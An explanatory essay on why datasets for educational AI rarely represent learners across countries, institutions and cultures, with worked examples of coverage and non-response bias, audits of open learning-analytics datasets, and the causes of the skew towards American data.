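# Why datasets for educational AI are rarely representative across countries, institutions and cultures, and what can be done about it

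## What it means for an educational dataset to be representative

Educational AI is software that learns from records of learners and then makes judgements about new ones, such as which student is likely to fail a course, what mark an essay deserves, or whether a child at a screen is bored or confused. A dataset is representative of a group of learners when what is true of the data is also approximately true of the group. Many educational datasets don't represent most of the world's learners, because they come from a few countries, especially the United States, and from the people researchers can reach most easily. Survey statisticians worked on this problem long before AI researchers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

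A model that flags students at risk of failing or dropping out can be imported, meaning that it learned from students elsewhere, or local. Marist College, in New York State, developed such a model under a grant programme for American higher education, and *Early Alert of Academically At-Risk Students*, by Jayaprakash, Moody and colleagues, reported how well it carried over to partner institutions. Jisc, which supplies digital services to British universities and colleges, later wanted a similar national service. Unicon (2016), the American IT firm that delivered parts of it, announced that Marist had trained the predictive model on British data. Although the design was American, this gave Jisc something closer to a local model than it would have had by using the American version unchanged.

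A dataset collected locally can still be unrepresentative. In the mid-2010s the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh worked with Microsoft to predict which pupils would leave school. *Azure Machine Learning targets high school dropouts* describes Microsoft's earlier work for the same purpose with public schools in Tacoma, Washington, but the Andhra Pradesh project used the state's own records. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the plan was to cover about 5 million pupils in 10,000 schools. The pilot covered 50,000 pupils from a little over 1,000 schools, all in the tenth standard, the year of the state board examination. Microsoft's Anil Bhansali said they chose that year because of the number of pupils who leave after it. The state also already held plenty of digital records for that year. Yet activists told The Wire that seven in ten girls in the state leave school before the tenth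 standard. Bhansali put the system's prediction rate at over 90%, but even if that figure is accurate for tenth-standard pupils, it doesn't show how well the system would work for pupils who leave earlier.

### The data and the fields that use them

Learning analytics, educational data mining and AI in education are research fields that all work with records like these. They overlap so much that *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) uses "learning analytics" for all three. The paper also relays a useful way of sorting the data by level of detail. The most detailed data are interaction logs, which record every click and answer in a learning program. Next comes what students produce, chiefly writing. Speech can be added to this group, since some language tests now score spoken answers by machine. The least detailed data are institutional records of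 enrolment, demographics and grades.

Each kind of dataset leaves out different people. A log includes only people who use the program, a collection of test essays includes only those who sat the test, and a school register includes only children who enrolled. Wadhwani AI, an Indian organisation, built an early-warning system for the state of Gujarat using a year of records for more than 10 million pupils, with a separate model for each grade from 3 to 8. The system covers the younger children whom the Andhra Pradesh pilot missed, but it cannot cover children who left school in grade 2.

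General-purpose language models have added a fourth kind of data, which is hardly educational. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) reports on a national pilot of one such model in schools. The model behind such a chatbot learned mostly from text that nobody gathered as a record of learning, so it is hard even to ask which learners the text describes.

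### Representative of whom

"Representative" has no agreed technical meaning. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) looked for a generally accepted definition and found several, two of which conflict. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, in which every group has the same share as in the population, or it can be a sample that contains enough of every relevant group, whatever the shares.

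Suppose 1% of a country's pupils speak a minority language at home. A proportional sample of 5,000 pupils would include about 50 of them, which is enough for estimating the national average but far too few for training an essay scorer that has to treat those pupils fairly. A sample with 1,000 of them would suit that purpose, but it would distort the national average unless the analyst weighted them back down. Proportional sampling also becomes impractical when a designer wants to match the population on several attributes at once, because the subgroups soon become too small.

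*Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on AI that detects skin cancer, presents the statistical definitions alongside a more practical one that epidemiologists often use, in which a sample is representative to the extent that it is suited to answering the question at hand. Under any of these definitions, a dataset can be representative only of a specified target. Even a dataset that perfectly represents Finnish fifteen-year-olds does not, by itself, assure a ministry in Peru that a model built on it will work there.

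Machine-learning practice makes it easy to forget that a dataset may not represent people outside it. Developers usually hold back a random part of their dataset and test the model on it. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that when researchers call such a subset representative, they may mean only that it resembles the dataset it came from. A good score on that subset is no evidence that the dataset resembles anyone outside it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also warn that when a dataset's makers neither claim nor deny that it is representative, other people reuse it as though it were.

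### Coverage and non-response

Survey statisticians distinguish between the target population, the sampling frame and the sample. The target population is the learners about whom somebody wants to draw a conclusion, the sampling frame is the list or platform from which learners are drawn, and the sample is the learners whose records end up in the data. In Andhra Pradesh, the target was the state's 5 million pupils, the frame was the digital records of the tenth standard, and the sample was 50,000 pupils. Many educational datasets have a frame that nobody deliberately chose, such as the customers of one tutoring program or the students at the researcher's own university.

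Coverage bias is the error that arises because some of the target population could never enter the data. *Methodological Background* (2013), a supplement to a study of telephone surveys in Europe, takes its definition of the underlying problem from the survey methodologist Robert Groves: people who are missing from the frame stay missing even if the researcher measures every single person on it. For an average, the size of the error follows from simple arithmetic:

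coverage bias = share not covered × (mean of the covered − mean of the uncovered)

In a hypothetical country, 60% of learners are online and average 520 points on a test, while the 40% who are offline average 440. The true mean is 0.6 × 520 + 0.4 × 440 = 488. A learning platform with data only on the online group would give a mean of 520, which is too high by 0.4 × (520 − 440) = 32 points, or about 6.6%.

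A larger sample does not reduce the 32-point error, and it makes the error harder to notice. Suppose scores among online learners have a standard deviation of 100. With 25 learners, the usual 95% interval runs from about 481 to 559, which includes the true average. With 10,000, it runs from 518 to 522, so the estimate looks precise even though the interval excludes the true average.

The formula multiplies two factors, so the error is small if either one is small. If the offline learners averaged 515, the platform would be off by only 2 points despite missing 40% of the country. But nobody can calculate the offline learners' average from the platform's own data. The European researchers solved this problem by interviewing people face to face and asking whether they had a landline. They could then compare landline owners with everyone interviewed to see how far off a landline survey would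 have been. A paper test in schools, with a question about internet access at home, would allow the same comparison for an online platform.

Non-response bias is the error that arises because those who take part differ from those who were asked and did not. The arithmetic is the same, with the share who did not respond in place of the share not covered. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, work it through for a survey of spending on clothes in which respondents average $201 a quarter:

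| Share who do not respond | Average of non-respondents | Error in the survey's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $228 | −$1.35 |
| 5% | $501 | −$15.00 |
| 40% | $228 | −$10.80 |
| 40% | $501 | −$120.00 |

Response rate alone is a poor guide to a survey's quality, because a survey with a 95% response rate can be less representative than one with 60% if the few people who don't respond are unusual enough.

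Coverage and non-response errors can occur together in a dataset of learners, and they add up. If only half of the online learners in the invented country agree to share their data, and they average 540 while the other half average 500, the average in the data will be 540. That is 52 points too high, with 32 points due to coverage and 20 to non-response. Institutions can also decline to share data. Over 50 universities and colleges signed up for the first phases of Jisc's service, and a university that volunteers probably keeps better records than one that doesn't.

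Refusals can also bias comparisons between groups. Groves and Couper show when the errors in the groups' averages do not cancel. Suppose participants outscore refusers by 40 points in each of two regions. If 10% refuse in the first region and 50% in the second, the first region's average will be 4 points too high and the second's 20 points too high, so the gap between the regions will be off by 16 points.

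### Difference in mix and difference in relationship

A model that predicts dropout depends less on averages than on relationships between variables, and missing learners can distort those too. Groves and Couper give the example of a regression line that is too steep because nonrespondents had unusual combinations of the two variables. *Coverage bias in variances, associations, and total error* (2010) raises the same concern about people outside the sampling frame, in this case American adults whom landline surveys miss because they have only a mobile phone.

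Two places can differ in two ways that matter here, and the remedies differ as well. There is a difference in mix when both places have the same kinds of learner in different proportions. There is a difference in relationship when the same sign predicts the outcome differently. Machine-learning researchers call a difference in mix "covariate shift" and a difference in relationship "concept shift". Here are three invented countries, each with an online course:

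| | Learners who log in rarely | Dropout among regular users | Dropout among rare users | Dropout overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Country B | 60% | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| Country C | 60% | 10% | 12% | 11.2% |

A and B differ only in mix. An analyst with data from A alone can get B right by counting each rare user three times and each regular user half, which gives 34%. (This works because A has some rare users to count. No weight can conjure up a kind of learner who is absent from the data.)

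C has the same mix of students as B, but a different relationship between use and completion. Perhaps mobile data are expensive there, so students download a week's material at once and study offline. The same reweighting gives 34%, three times the true rate, and a model trained on A's data would flag C's rare users, although 88% of them will finish. Nobody could detect this mistake from A's records, so somebody has to collect outcomes in C.

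In practice, researchers have to infer whether groups differ only in their mix of students or also in how students' behaviour relates to their feelings. The clearest evidence in education comes from programs that detect from a student's behaviour on a learning platform whether the student is bored, frustrated, confused or engaged. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a chapter for the OECD, describe work by Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues on American students in which detectors trained on urban students did worse on rural ones, and vice versa. A detector trained on urban, rural and suburban students together did worse for each group than a detector trained on that group alone. If the groups had differed only in mix, pooling them should have done little harm, because the pooled data included more of every kind of student. The same behaviour on screen probably went with different feelings in different places,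 although a simple model may also perform poorly when trained on a varied pool.

Baker and colleagues contrast this with a study of classroom talk whose models did not differ between urban and rural schools. Whether models differ seems to depend on what they predict, so a developer cannot assume either result.

### Country, institution and culture

Psychologists argued about representative samples before the question reached educational AI. Arnett (2008), in *The neglected 95%*, analysed six leading journals of the American Psychological Association and found that their authors, samples and editors were predominantly American, although Americans make up less than 5% of the world's population. Two years later, *The weirdest people in the world?*, by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, introduced the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for the societies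 that supply most research participants. Their review of comparative experiments, on topics from visual perception to fairness, found that people from these societies are often outliers, which makes them a poor basis for claims about people in general.

Change since then has been slow. *The neglected 95% revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2021) found that the American share in the same journals had fallen to just over 60%, and that other Western countries accounted for most of the difference. According to InSight+, an Australian medical magazine, the journals by then represented about 11% of humanity.

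WEIRD is a good warning but a crude category, because it puts Estonia and the United States in one group and most of the world in another. Henrich and his colleagues also found differences within the WEIRD group, both between Americans and other Westerners and between American university students and other Americans.

An educational dataset can be representative, or fail to be, at the level of country, institution or culture. A country sets the curriculum, the examinations and the rules on privacy. An institution decides whom it admits, how it grades and what teachers do with the software. Its students resemble one another, so extra students from one school add less information than the same number from new schools (statisticians call this loss the design effect). A culture is a set of shared habits and expectations, for instance about whether a pupil who is stuck should ask for help. It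 can span several countries or be one of several within a country. A dataset can be broad at one level and narrow at another. For example, a national online university might provide data on a million students, but they would all belong to one institution.

A student's country is therefore a poor stand-in for their culture. An education official told The Wire that in Andhra Pradesh, pupils in English-medium schools tend to drop out less than pupils taught in the local language. Anita Kumar, of the charity Plan India, said that in tribal and forest areas the school is rarely within the official one kilometre of a girl's home. A model could fail in any of these settings even if its training data were accurately described as Indian. Researchers still use nationality largely because the data is available. Baker and colleagues list it, with race and gender, among the few categories that researchers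 commonly collect or receive, and few records contain anything closer to culture, such as the language a family speaks at home.

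## How to check whom an existing dataset describes

Most people who build or judge educational AI start with a dataset that somebody else collected. Before asking whether it suits their own learners, they have to find out whose records it contains. They need to establish where the records came from, work out who is missing, compare the groups in the data with the target population, and keep a list of what nobody recorded. The order matters because they cannot tell who is missing without knowing which schools or which app supplied the data.

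### Where the records came from

An auditor should look for the dataset's country, institution, period, platform, level of education, subject and language. The paper that introduced the dataset usually supplies some of these, but the auditor should check the file too. Švábenský and colleagues, who compiled a list of 172 open datasets in learning analytics, sometimes found that a paper and its file disagreed, such as when a paper reported 1,000 students and the file held 990 student IDs. Some files contain no data from real students. One dataset on the list, *Students Performance in Exams*, consists of marks for synthetic students, and someone who found it by its title could easily mistake them for real ones.

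The relevant country is the learners' own, which may differ from that of the people who published the data. The list includes forum posts from Stanford's online classes, which anyone in the world could join, so "United States" would describe the university better than the people who wrote the posts. The label "worldwide" is no more informative. Švábenský and colleagues use it for apps such as the language-learning program Duolingo, whose users live in many countries but all own a device and chose to install the app.

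An auditor should record the language of the material separately from the language of the learners. EdNet, a popular set of logs from an English-tutoring service, comes from the South Korean company Riiid, so the material is in English but the learners mostly speak Korean. To check which institutions a dataset covers, the auditor should count schools as well as students.

The period a dataset covers is easy to overlook. The most popular dataset on the list covers the school year 2009–10, and 12 papers from 2020 to 2024 used it. Its pupils were learning mathematics before most schools had tablets and before any had chatbots.

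### Who is missing, and what nobody recorded

A dataset can lose learners at several stages. Some are missing from the sampling frame, others refuse to take part, and researchers may then drop people whose records seem too sparse to analyse. Dropping sparse records can badly skew the dataset. In the previous section's invented country C, for example, a rule that removes students who seldom log in would remove most of the rare users, who study offline and nearly all finish. Students in some places can also ask for their data to be deleted, after which the dataset no longer matches the paper that describes it. An auditor should therefore look for the number of learners at each stage, from the original list to the final file.

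The next step is to compare groups, which requires knowing the groups to which the learners belong. Published work often leaves this out. Paquette, Li and colleagues, in *Who's learning?* (2020), read the 385 papers, posters aside, that the educational data mining community published in its journal and at its conference from 2015 to 2019. They judged that demographic information could have mattered in 288 of them. Of those, 72% reported at least one of six categories:

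| Category | Share of the 288 papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Level of education | 59% |
| Geographic location | 43% |
| Gender | 25% |
| Age | 19% |
| Race or ethnicity | 9% |
| Socio-economic status | 5% |

The two most common categories are the ones that researchers can fill in without asking any student a question. "Ninth graders from a small suburban district" describes everybody in one phrase, and Paquette and colleagues warn that such phrases make a group look more uniform than it is. Researchers rarely reported the more sensitive categories, which have more to do with unequal schooling. (The six follow the American education department's statistics, and whether they mean the same thing elsewhere is a separate problem.)

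Only 44 of the 288 papers (15%) went beyond reporting demographic information and used it in their analysis, mostly to study differences between groups or to give a model more inputs. Just five papers (about 2%) used it to check whether a model worked equally well for different groups. This check takes little extra work once the information exists. In one of the five papers, Kai and colleagues (2017) trained a model on the behaviour of online students, without using gender or race as inputs, and then measured its accuracy separately for each gender and race.

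Where the information exists, a simple table can show the comparison. Suppose a developer wants an essay scorer for an invented country where 45% of secondary pupils live in rural areas, and finds 4,000 local essays, one per pupil. In the file, 600 pupils are marked as rural, 2,200 are marked as urban, and the other 1,200 are left blank.

| Group | Share of target population | Pupils marked | Share of marked pupils | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
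|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 45% | 600 | 21% | 15% | 45% |
| Urban | 55% | 2,200 | 79% | 55% | 85% |

The last two columns come from assigning all 1,200 blanks first to one group and then to the other. Rural pupils could have their proper share only if every blank belonged to a rural pupil, so the developer can be almost sure that the dataset has too few of them. If the file did not record pupils' home language, the possible share of minority-language pupils would run from 0% to 100%, and the entry should be "unknown".

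Auditors often record zero datasets for a country when they should record "unknown". *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of 13,462 records of datasets for language software, is a useful model. Only 2,447 of the records, about 18%, state which country the data represent, and 39 of the world's 197 countries appear in none of them. The compilers treat this as a gap in documentation, which leaves open whether data on those countries exist. They also separate the countries that a dataset's makers stated from those that the compilers inferred, so readers can see how much rests on inference. With stated countries alone, 79.2% of the combinations of country and language task have no recorded dataset, and adding the inferred countries lowers this only to 75.0%.

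### Auditing a whole field

Švábenský and colleagues applied much the same procedure to learning analytics. After an AI tool gave inaccurate results, two of them divided up all 1,125 full and short papers from the field's three main conferences between 2020 and 2024 and searched them by hand for datasets that other researchers could obtain and use. Of the 1,076 papers that worked with data, 204 had provided or used such a dataset, for a total of 172 different datasets.

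| Where the data came from | Datasets |
|---|---|
| A known country or continent | 96 |
| "Worldwide" | 18 |
| Not stated | 49 |
| Not applicable (simulated students, or questions without students) | 9 |

The United States supplied 56 datasets, China 7 and Brazil 5. India, whose schools enrol about 250 million children, supplied 4. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom supplied 3 each, and Colombia, Ireland, South Korea and Switzerland 2 each.

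The American share depends on the treatment of the 49 datasets without a stated place. Leaving them out gives 56 of 96, or 58%, but this assumes that the unplaced datasets resemble the placed ones. The method from the essay example gives the limits:

| Assumption about the 49 unplaced datasets | American datasets | All datasets | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They resemble the 96 placed ones | 56 | 96 | 58% |
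| None is American | 56 | 145 | 39% |
| All are American | 105 | 145 | 72% |

So the data don't quite establish that most open datasets are American, and Švábenský and colleagues go too far when they write that the "vast majority" are. My guess would be

 that the true share lies in the upper half of that range, since authors tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and by a count that the survey cites, nine in ten core authors at two of the three conferences work in the United States. Even the lowest figure is strikingly high. The United States has roughly 75 million pupils and students in a world total of around 1.7 billion, or between 4% and 5%, so at 39% it would still have about nine times its share of the world's learners.

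These are percentages of datasets, and percentages of students could look very different. Among the 107 datasets for which the survey gives a number of students, the median is 478. Fifty-six datasets of that size would hold about 27,000 students. One of the Brazilian datasets contains records from the national high school exam, which millions of people take every year, but it counts the same as a laboratory study with 40 volunteers.

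The datasets are also narrow in level and subject. School pupils appear in 94 of them and university students in 55, while only 8 cover people learning for their jobs. Of the school datasets, 40 cover middle school and only 11 cover elementary school, although that level enrols more of the world's learners than any other. The level is unclear for 36 datasets. Mathematics and statistics account for 52 datasets, languages for 32, and the social and behavioural sciences for only 5. And 26 datasets come from artificial settings such as laboratory studies, where students may not behave as they do in class.

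Researchers concentrate on a few of these datasets. While 132 of the 172 appear in only one paper, 20 appear in three or more and account for about 40% of all uses. Four of the 20 come from ASSISTments, an American online tutoring system for mathematics. The full list has 16 ASSISTments datasets, as many as China, Brazil and India supply together. A researcher who reports that a method worked on three of them has tested it on only one platform in one country. Researchers also reuse some data from other countries. The Korean EdNet was used in 11 papers, and records from Britain's Open University in 6.

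The survey's coverage is also incomplete. The other 872 papers used data that outsiders could not readily obtain, and nobody knows whether those data are more or less American than the open datasets. Some countries' laws make it harder to publish student records, so open datasets may over-represent places with looser rules. Švábenský and colleagues also requested the 35 datasets that papers had offered on request, with a reminder after 15 days, and received 18. Twelve requests got no reply, three were refused, one took more than a month, and one failed because no author's e-mail address still worked.

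### Why other counts give other figures

Baek and Doleck (2024) compared WEIRD and non-WEIRD research in learning analytics. They examined 360 studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that at least 58% had WEIRD samples. The match with the 58% above is a coincidence. Baek and Doleck counted studies whether or not anyone could obtain the data, and they counted countries such as Germany and Australia as WEIRD along with the United States, so the American share of their studies must be smaller than the WEIRD share. Their figure is also a minimum, whereas the 58% for open datasets is a middle estimate that could be too high or too low.

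The two groups of studies also differed in topic. Studies of WEIRD samples concentrated on how students regulate their own learning and respond to feedback, while studies of other samples concentrated on collaboration and the social side of learning. Data added from new countries may therefore record different activities, which makes direct comparison difficult. Some of the analysis software also handled certain languages poorly, so an existing dataset can still be hard to use.

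Even counting all 49 unplaced datasets and all 18 worldwide ones as American, only 123 of the 163 open datasets in learning analytics, or 75%, would be American. People often say that 80% of educational datasets are American, which is too high for these datasets, and no published count seems to support it. The closest statement in the literature is in an OECD chapter, where Baker, Hawn and Lee write that work on algorithmic bias in education is "extremely focused" on algorithms used in the United States. They are describing studies of bias, a small part of the field, but a reader could easily extend the statement to educational data in general.

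Research on generative AI shows why it is necessary to check whom the data describe separately for each kind of evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a Stanford collection of research relevant to AI in schools ("K-12" means kindergarten to twelfth grade in the American system). By October 2025 the collection held over 800 papers, of which 20 gave strong evidence about cause and effect. None of those 20 was a high-quality study of American school pupils. Much of the research took place in other countries, with participants over 18, or in constrained conditions such as a single 20-minute experiment.

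In this case, an American school district has to rely on evidence from abroad. It faces the same questions as a ministry in Peru with an American dropout model, and a few more, because the participants may differ from its pupils in age as well as country. America's earlier lead in data does not help much, since logs from a 2010 mathematics tutor contain nothing about what pupils do with a chatbot.

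### What the makers of a dataset should write down

Someone once knew most of the information missing from these counts. The researchers who collected the 49 datasets with no identified country presumably knew what country they were in, and could have recorded it in a few words. Švábenský and colleagues found that 62 of the 172 datasets (36%) lacked a data dictionary, which explains what each column means and what values it can take. Without one, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a column headed "region" refers to the pupil's home or to the school.

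Their remedy is an eight-point checklist called PRACTICE. It asks researchers to prepare for sharing before they collect anything, refine and anonymise the data, add documentation, choose a stable repository, license the data clearly, indicate in the paper where the data are, make the dataset easy to cite, and use other people's datasets responsibly. The advice on repositories comes from experience. One author had let a web domain that once hosted a dataset lapse, and its new owner was using it to promote online gambling.

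The point about documentation is the most relevant to representativeness because it calls for the number of participants and for where and how the researchers collected the data. It omits the target population, the sampling frame and the number of people who refused. An auditor could therefore be unable to estimate coverage or non-response bias even when a dataset satisfies the checklist, so it would help if the dataset's makers also reported those three details.

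Anonymising a dataset can make it harder to audit. Švábenský and colleagues advise removing potentially sensitive attributes such as demographics, partly because researchers no longer recommend them as inputs to predictive models. But even if a model should not use these attributes, they may be the only way to check whether it treats groups alike, a check that Paquette and colleagues found in 2% of papers. Privacy is still a serious reason for caution, especially with children, whom somebody might identify by combining files. One compromise is to remove the attributes from the public file and publish a separate table of group totals, with very small groups merged. An auditor could then compare the dataset with its target population, but could not test a model on each group. For that, systems such as MORF let outside researchers run an analysis on student data without seeing the records.

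Documentation is more useful when everyone records the same things. *Mapping the Public Goods Behind Education AI* (2026), by the American education non-profit Digital Promise, reports on a scan of public repositories that found more than 1,500 records of datasets, benchmarks, curriculum materials and similar resources. About 80% had some documentation, but 61% did not specify a grade span, so users could not tell whether they concerned small children or adults. Digital Promise wants every record to state what the resource contains, where it came from, whom it represents, how it was collected, and what limits apply to its use. If repositories made these required fields, a developer in Kenya could search for lower-secondary data from East Africa and find out in a minute whether there was any, instead of reading hundreds of papers.

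Researchers also need to state how widely their results apply. Psychologists have discussed this for longer. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, 2026), a study of how psychologists report their participants, cites the call by Simons and colleagues (2017) for caution in generalising from WEIRD samples. Simons and colleagues proposed that every empirical paper state which population its findings are expected to apply to, and why. For a dropout model, such a statement might read: "We trained this model on first-year students at two public universities in one American state between 2021 and 2023. We expect it to work at similar universities in that state. We have not tested it on part-time students, who made up 3% of the data, or in any other country." A reader in another country would then know to test the model locally before using it.

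## Why the data come from so few countries and institutions

Before a learner's record becomes part of a dataset that other people can use, somebody has to want to study that learner, the learner has to use something that keeps records, whoever holds the records has to release them, and a paper about them has to appear where other researchers will look. Countries and institutions drop out at every step. Researchers have counted the losses at some steps, while the losses at other steps have a reasonable explanation but little evidence to support it.

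### Who does the research

Researchers find it easiest to study learners close to home, so where they work affects whose data they collect. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (Švábenský, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 936 full and short papers that the Learning Analytics and Knowledge conference (LAK) published from 2011 to 2025. It counted each country once per paper, however many of the paper's authors worked there.

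| Country or region | Papers with at least one author there | Share of the 936 papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 451 | 48% |
| Australia | 191 | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 111 | 12% |
| Canada | 67 | 7% |
| Germany | 61 | 7% |
| Netherlands | 49 | 5% |
| Spain | 27 | 3% |
| Hong Kong | 26 | 3% |
| Mainland China | 26 | 3% |
| Brazil | 23 | 2% |

Fifty countries or regions have published at LAK at least once, including 48 United Nations members, a quarter of its membership. Costa Rica was the only newcomer in the last three years, and 11 countries or regions have published nothing there in the last five. Of the 2,033 individual authors, 71% have only one LAK paper. The study doesn't break that figure down by country, so it is unclear whether newcomers from poorer countries leave sooner than others.

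These figures describe where authors work, which can differ from where their data come from. But 70% of the papers have authors from only one country, which makes local data more likely. The concentration is also strong in research on predicting students' outcomes, the kind of work that produces dropout models. The United States was the largest contributor to this research in every period, and by 2021–2025 the topic had one of the lowest rates of collaboration between countries.

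Švábenský and colleagues also examined who funded the papers from 2020 to 2025. They took funders' names from the acknowledgements and used software to sort the abstracts into six topics by similarity of meaning. Funders spread their support unevenly across these topics, and the pattern was much too strong to be chance. The American National Science Foundation mostly supported outcome prediction, automated feedback, research on how students regulate their own study, and work with sensors and video. Universities' internal grants went to similar topics, with more for the social side of learning. The other three of the five largest sources of support were the American government's Institute of Education Sciences, the Australian Research Council and the Swiss Jacobs Foundation.

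Funding and research topics are therefore linked, but it is hard to tell which influences the other. Funders may steer researchers towards a topic, or researchers may apply to funders that already favour theirs. Acknowledgements are also an incomplete record of funding, and the study did not match funders to the countries where the learners lived. National science councils mostly fund work at home, so American funding probably does produce American data, but confirming this would require counting learners by country for each funder.

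### Where researchers meet

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the location of a conference can affect who gets into the literature. Between 2002 and 2013, the two leading conferences on AI in education met twelve times. Four meetings were in the United States, and only two were outside the WEIRD countries, in Brazil in 2004 and Taiwan in 2006. In the papers from these twelve meetings, no learner sample with a traceable origin came from Africa, almost none came from South America, and no first author worked at an African institution. Many papers did not state the country clearly, so some of the samples' origins are inferred from indirect clues.

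Of the twelve meetings, the one in Brazil had the highest share of Latin American papers and the one in Taiwan had the highest share of Asian papers. They drew 187 and 202 submissions, the sixth and fourth highest totals, although some researchers worry that distant venues would lower attendance and quality. Two meetings are little evidence for a general rule, and a local host probably helps researchers publish work they have already done more than it leads to new work. If so, part of the gap in the literature exists because existing research is not visible, which is easier to fix than a shortage of research.

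Twelve established researchers commented on all or most of these counts. All accepted that American and Western researchers dominated the field and thought this was likely to influence it to some extent. Several objected to the word "bias" because nobody had shown how the imbalance affected the field's results. This is a good objection, because a count of countries cannot show whether the missing learners differ in whatever the researcher is measuring. Learners did seem to differ in the case of the urban and rural detectors that Baker and colleagues describe, though within one country.

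Others on the panel pointed out that the field reaches varied groups inside the United States, which a count by country cannot show. Several said a more direct obstacle is that some reviewers don't regard a test of cultural differences as a new finding. That would discourage the studies that could settle the argument about bias. Nobody at an African institution could qualify for the panel, because members needed several papers at these conferences and repeated service on their programme committees.

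### English

Hong Kong and mainland China have the same number of LAK papers, although the mainland has nearly 200 times as many people. Most universities in Hong Kong teach in English, but they also have more money per student and closer ties abroad, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language. Language may also matter in psychology. Japan and South Korea are rich and do a lot of research but hardly appear in the American journals that Arnett analysed, so money can't be the only explanation there.

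There is better evidence about what reviewers of the literature read. *Who cites whom?* (Buntins, Bedenlier and Zawacki-Richter, 2025) started from 446 research syntheses in educational technology (papers that collect and summarise earlier studies). Of the 95 with at least one American-based author, 69% searched ERIC, a database funded by the US Department of Education, compared with 44% of the rest (the raw counts imply 54%, which still leaves a gap). The American group searched Web of Science and Scopus, which are more international, much less often than the rest, and none of them searched SciELO, which covers Latin American research.

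Buntins and colleagues traced 5,853 references in the American syntheses and found that 52% had American authors. Researchers elsewhere read these syntheses widely. Authors in China wrote 11% of the papers that cited the syntheses, but only 1% of the studies the syntheses cited.

The 52% may not show a preference for American work, because a neutral reviewer would arrive at the same figure if Americans wrote about half of the relevant studies. A comparison with the references in the other 351 syntheses would help, but the analysis did not include one. Some of its country data also look unreliable. Chile ties with Britain for second place among the references, probably because of an error in assigning authors to countries. The difference in databases is the safer finding, but Web of Science and Scopus also favour journals in English, so researchers outside the United States who rely on them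 will miss local work too.

How far this affects datasets can only be inferred. A researcher who looks for data by reading reviews will mostly come across American studies, and the same team found that only 12% of the 446 syntheses discussed how geography or the education system might limit their results. Searching only English-language sources also distorts the counts of datasets. The survey of open datasets in the previous section covered three English-language conferences, so it would miss a dataset that a Brazilian team described in a Portuguese-language journal. Some of the apparent shortage of data from outside the United States must come from such omissions, and a search of journals in Portuguese, Spanish or Chinese would show how much.

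### Which learners leave digital records

Learners who never go online leave no clicks. According to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, now use the internet, up from 74% in 2025, and 2 billion do not. The gap between rich and poor countries is much wider than that average suggests, as 王 (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua:

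| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| Own a mobile phone (aged 10 and over) | Over 95% | 57% |
| Live within 5G coverage | 86% | 4% |

Within countries, urban people are more likely to be online than rural people (82% against 63%), as are people aged 15 to 24 compared with everyone else (86% against 74%). A platform's records will therefore over-represent urban people even in a country where the platform is popular. The cost of devices and data, and a lack of digital skills, are likelier reasons for being offline than a lack of signal, because 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network.

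The digital divide is a real cause of missing data, but it explains less than people tend to assume. Internet use in high-income countries is about three times that in low-income countries, yet the United States has about 47 times as many open datasets per learner as India, which isn't a low-income country. Connectivity also can't explain why other rich countries supply so few datasets. Britain, France, Germany and Japan together have about as many people as the United States and are about as well connected, but they supplied 12 open datasets, compared with 56 from the United States.

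Offline learners can leave records if someone digitises their work on paper. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, the authorities used AI to score the paper worksheets of 4.5 million learners, according to the World Bank's *The future is Africa*. In Kenya, nearly 400,000 children use a learning program called EIDU. Records on this scale far exceed the typical open dataset, so the obstacle in such places may be what happens to the records after they are collected.

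The market for educational software adds to the effect of connectivity, because regions with fewer products produce fewer logs. The same World Bank article, which staff of the Gates Foundation and the non-profit Fab AI helped to write, argues that most AI products for education suit high-income countries better because infrastructure and data are different there. DevelopmentAid's *ADQ and Gates Foundation partner to boost learning with AI in Africa* reports that sub-Saharan Africa receives 2% of the world's venture capital for educational technology, although it has about 15% of the world's people. The World Bank article also states that only 0.2% of the data used to train AI comes from Africa and South America, but this figure deserves caution because the article gives no source and it is unclear what the figure counts.

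### Who holds the records

The governments of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat hold records of millions of pupils, yet India contributes almost nothing to the open datasets. Among companies, Riiid published the logs of its English-tutoring service, and researchers all over the world now use Korean data as a result. Other companies understandably keep their logs private, because the logs are commercially valuable and a leak would be embarrassing. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies have refused to share, so the size of this loss is unknown.

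Digital Promise's *Blueprints for Better AI in Education* summarises more than 100 responses from researchers, start-ups and teachers on what AI for schools needs. Respondents pointed to untapped sources of data that schools already have, including registers, online learning systems, and the individual plans that American schools write for pupils with disabilities. They also asked for standard legal frameworks and consent templates. People who answer such a call have usually tried to share data and run into trouble, so their responses are good evidence that the legal work is an obstacle, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it prevents sharing.

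Australia's example suggests that where open data come from depends heavily on what happens between research and release. Australians contributed to 191 LAK papers, but at most four of the 96 open datasets with a known location could be Australian. The two counts cover different years and conferences, so the comparison is rough, but many Australian researchers evidently study learners whose records never become public. The reason could be privacy law, cautious university lawyers, or the difficulty of anonymising data from one university's courses, where classmates may recognise one another. Separating these explanations would require asking researchers in several countries why they did not publish their data.

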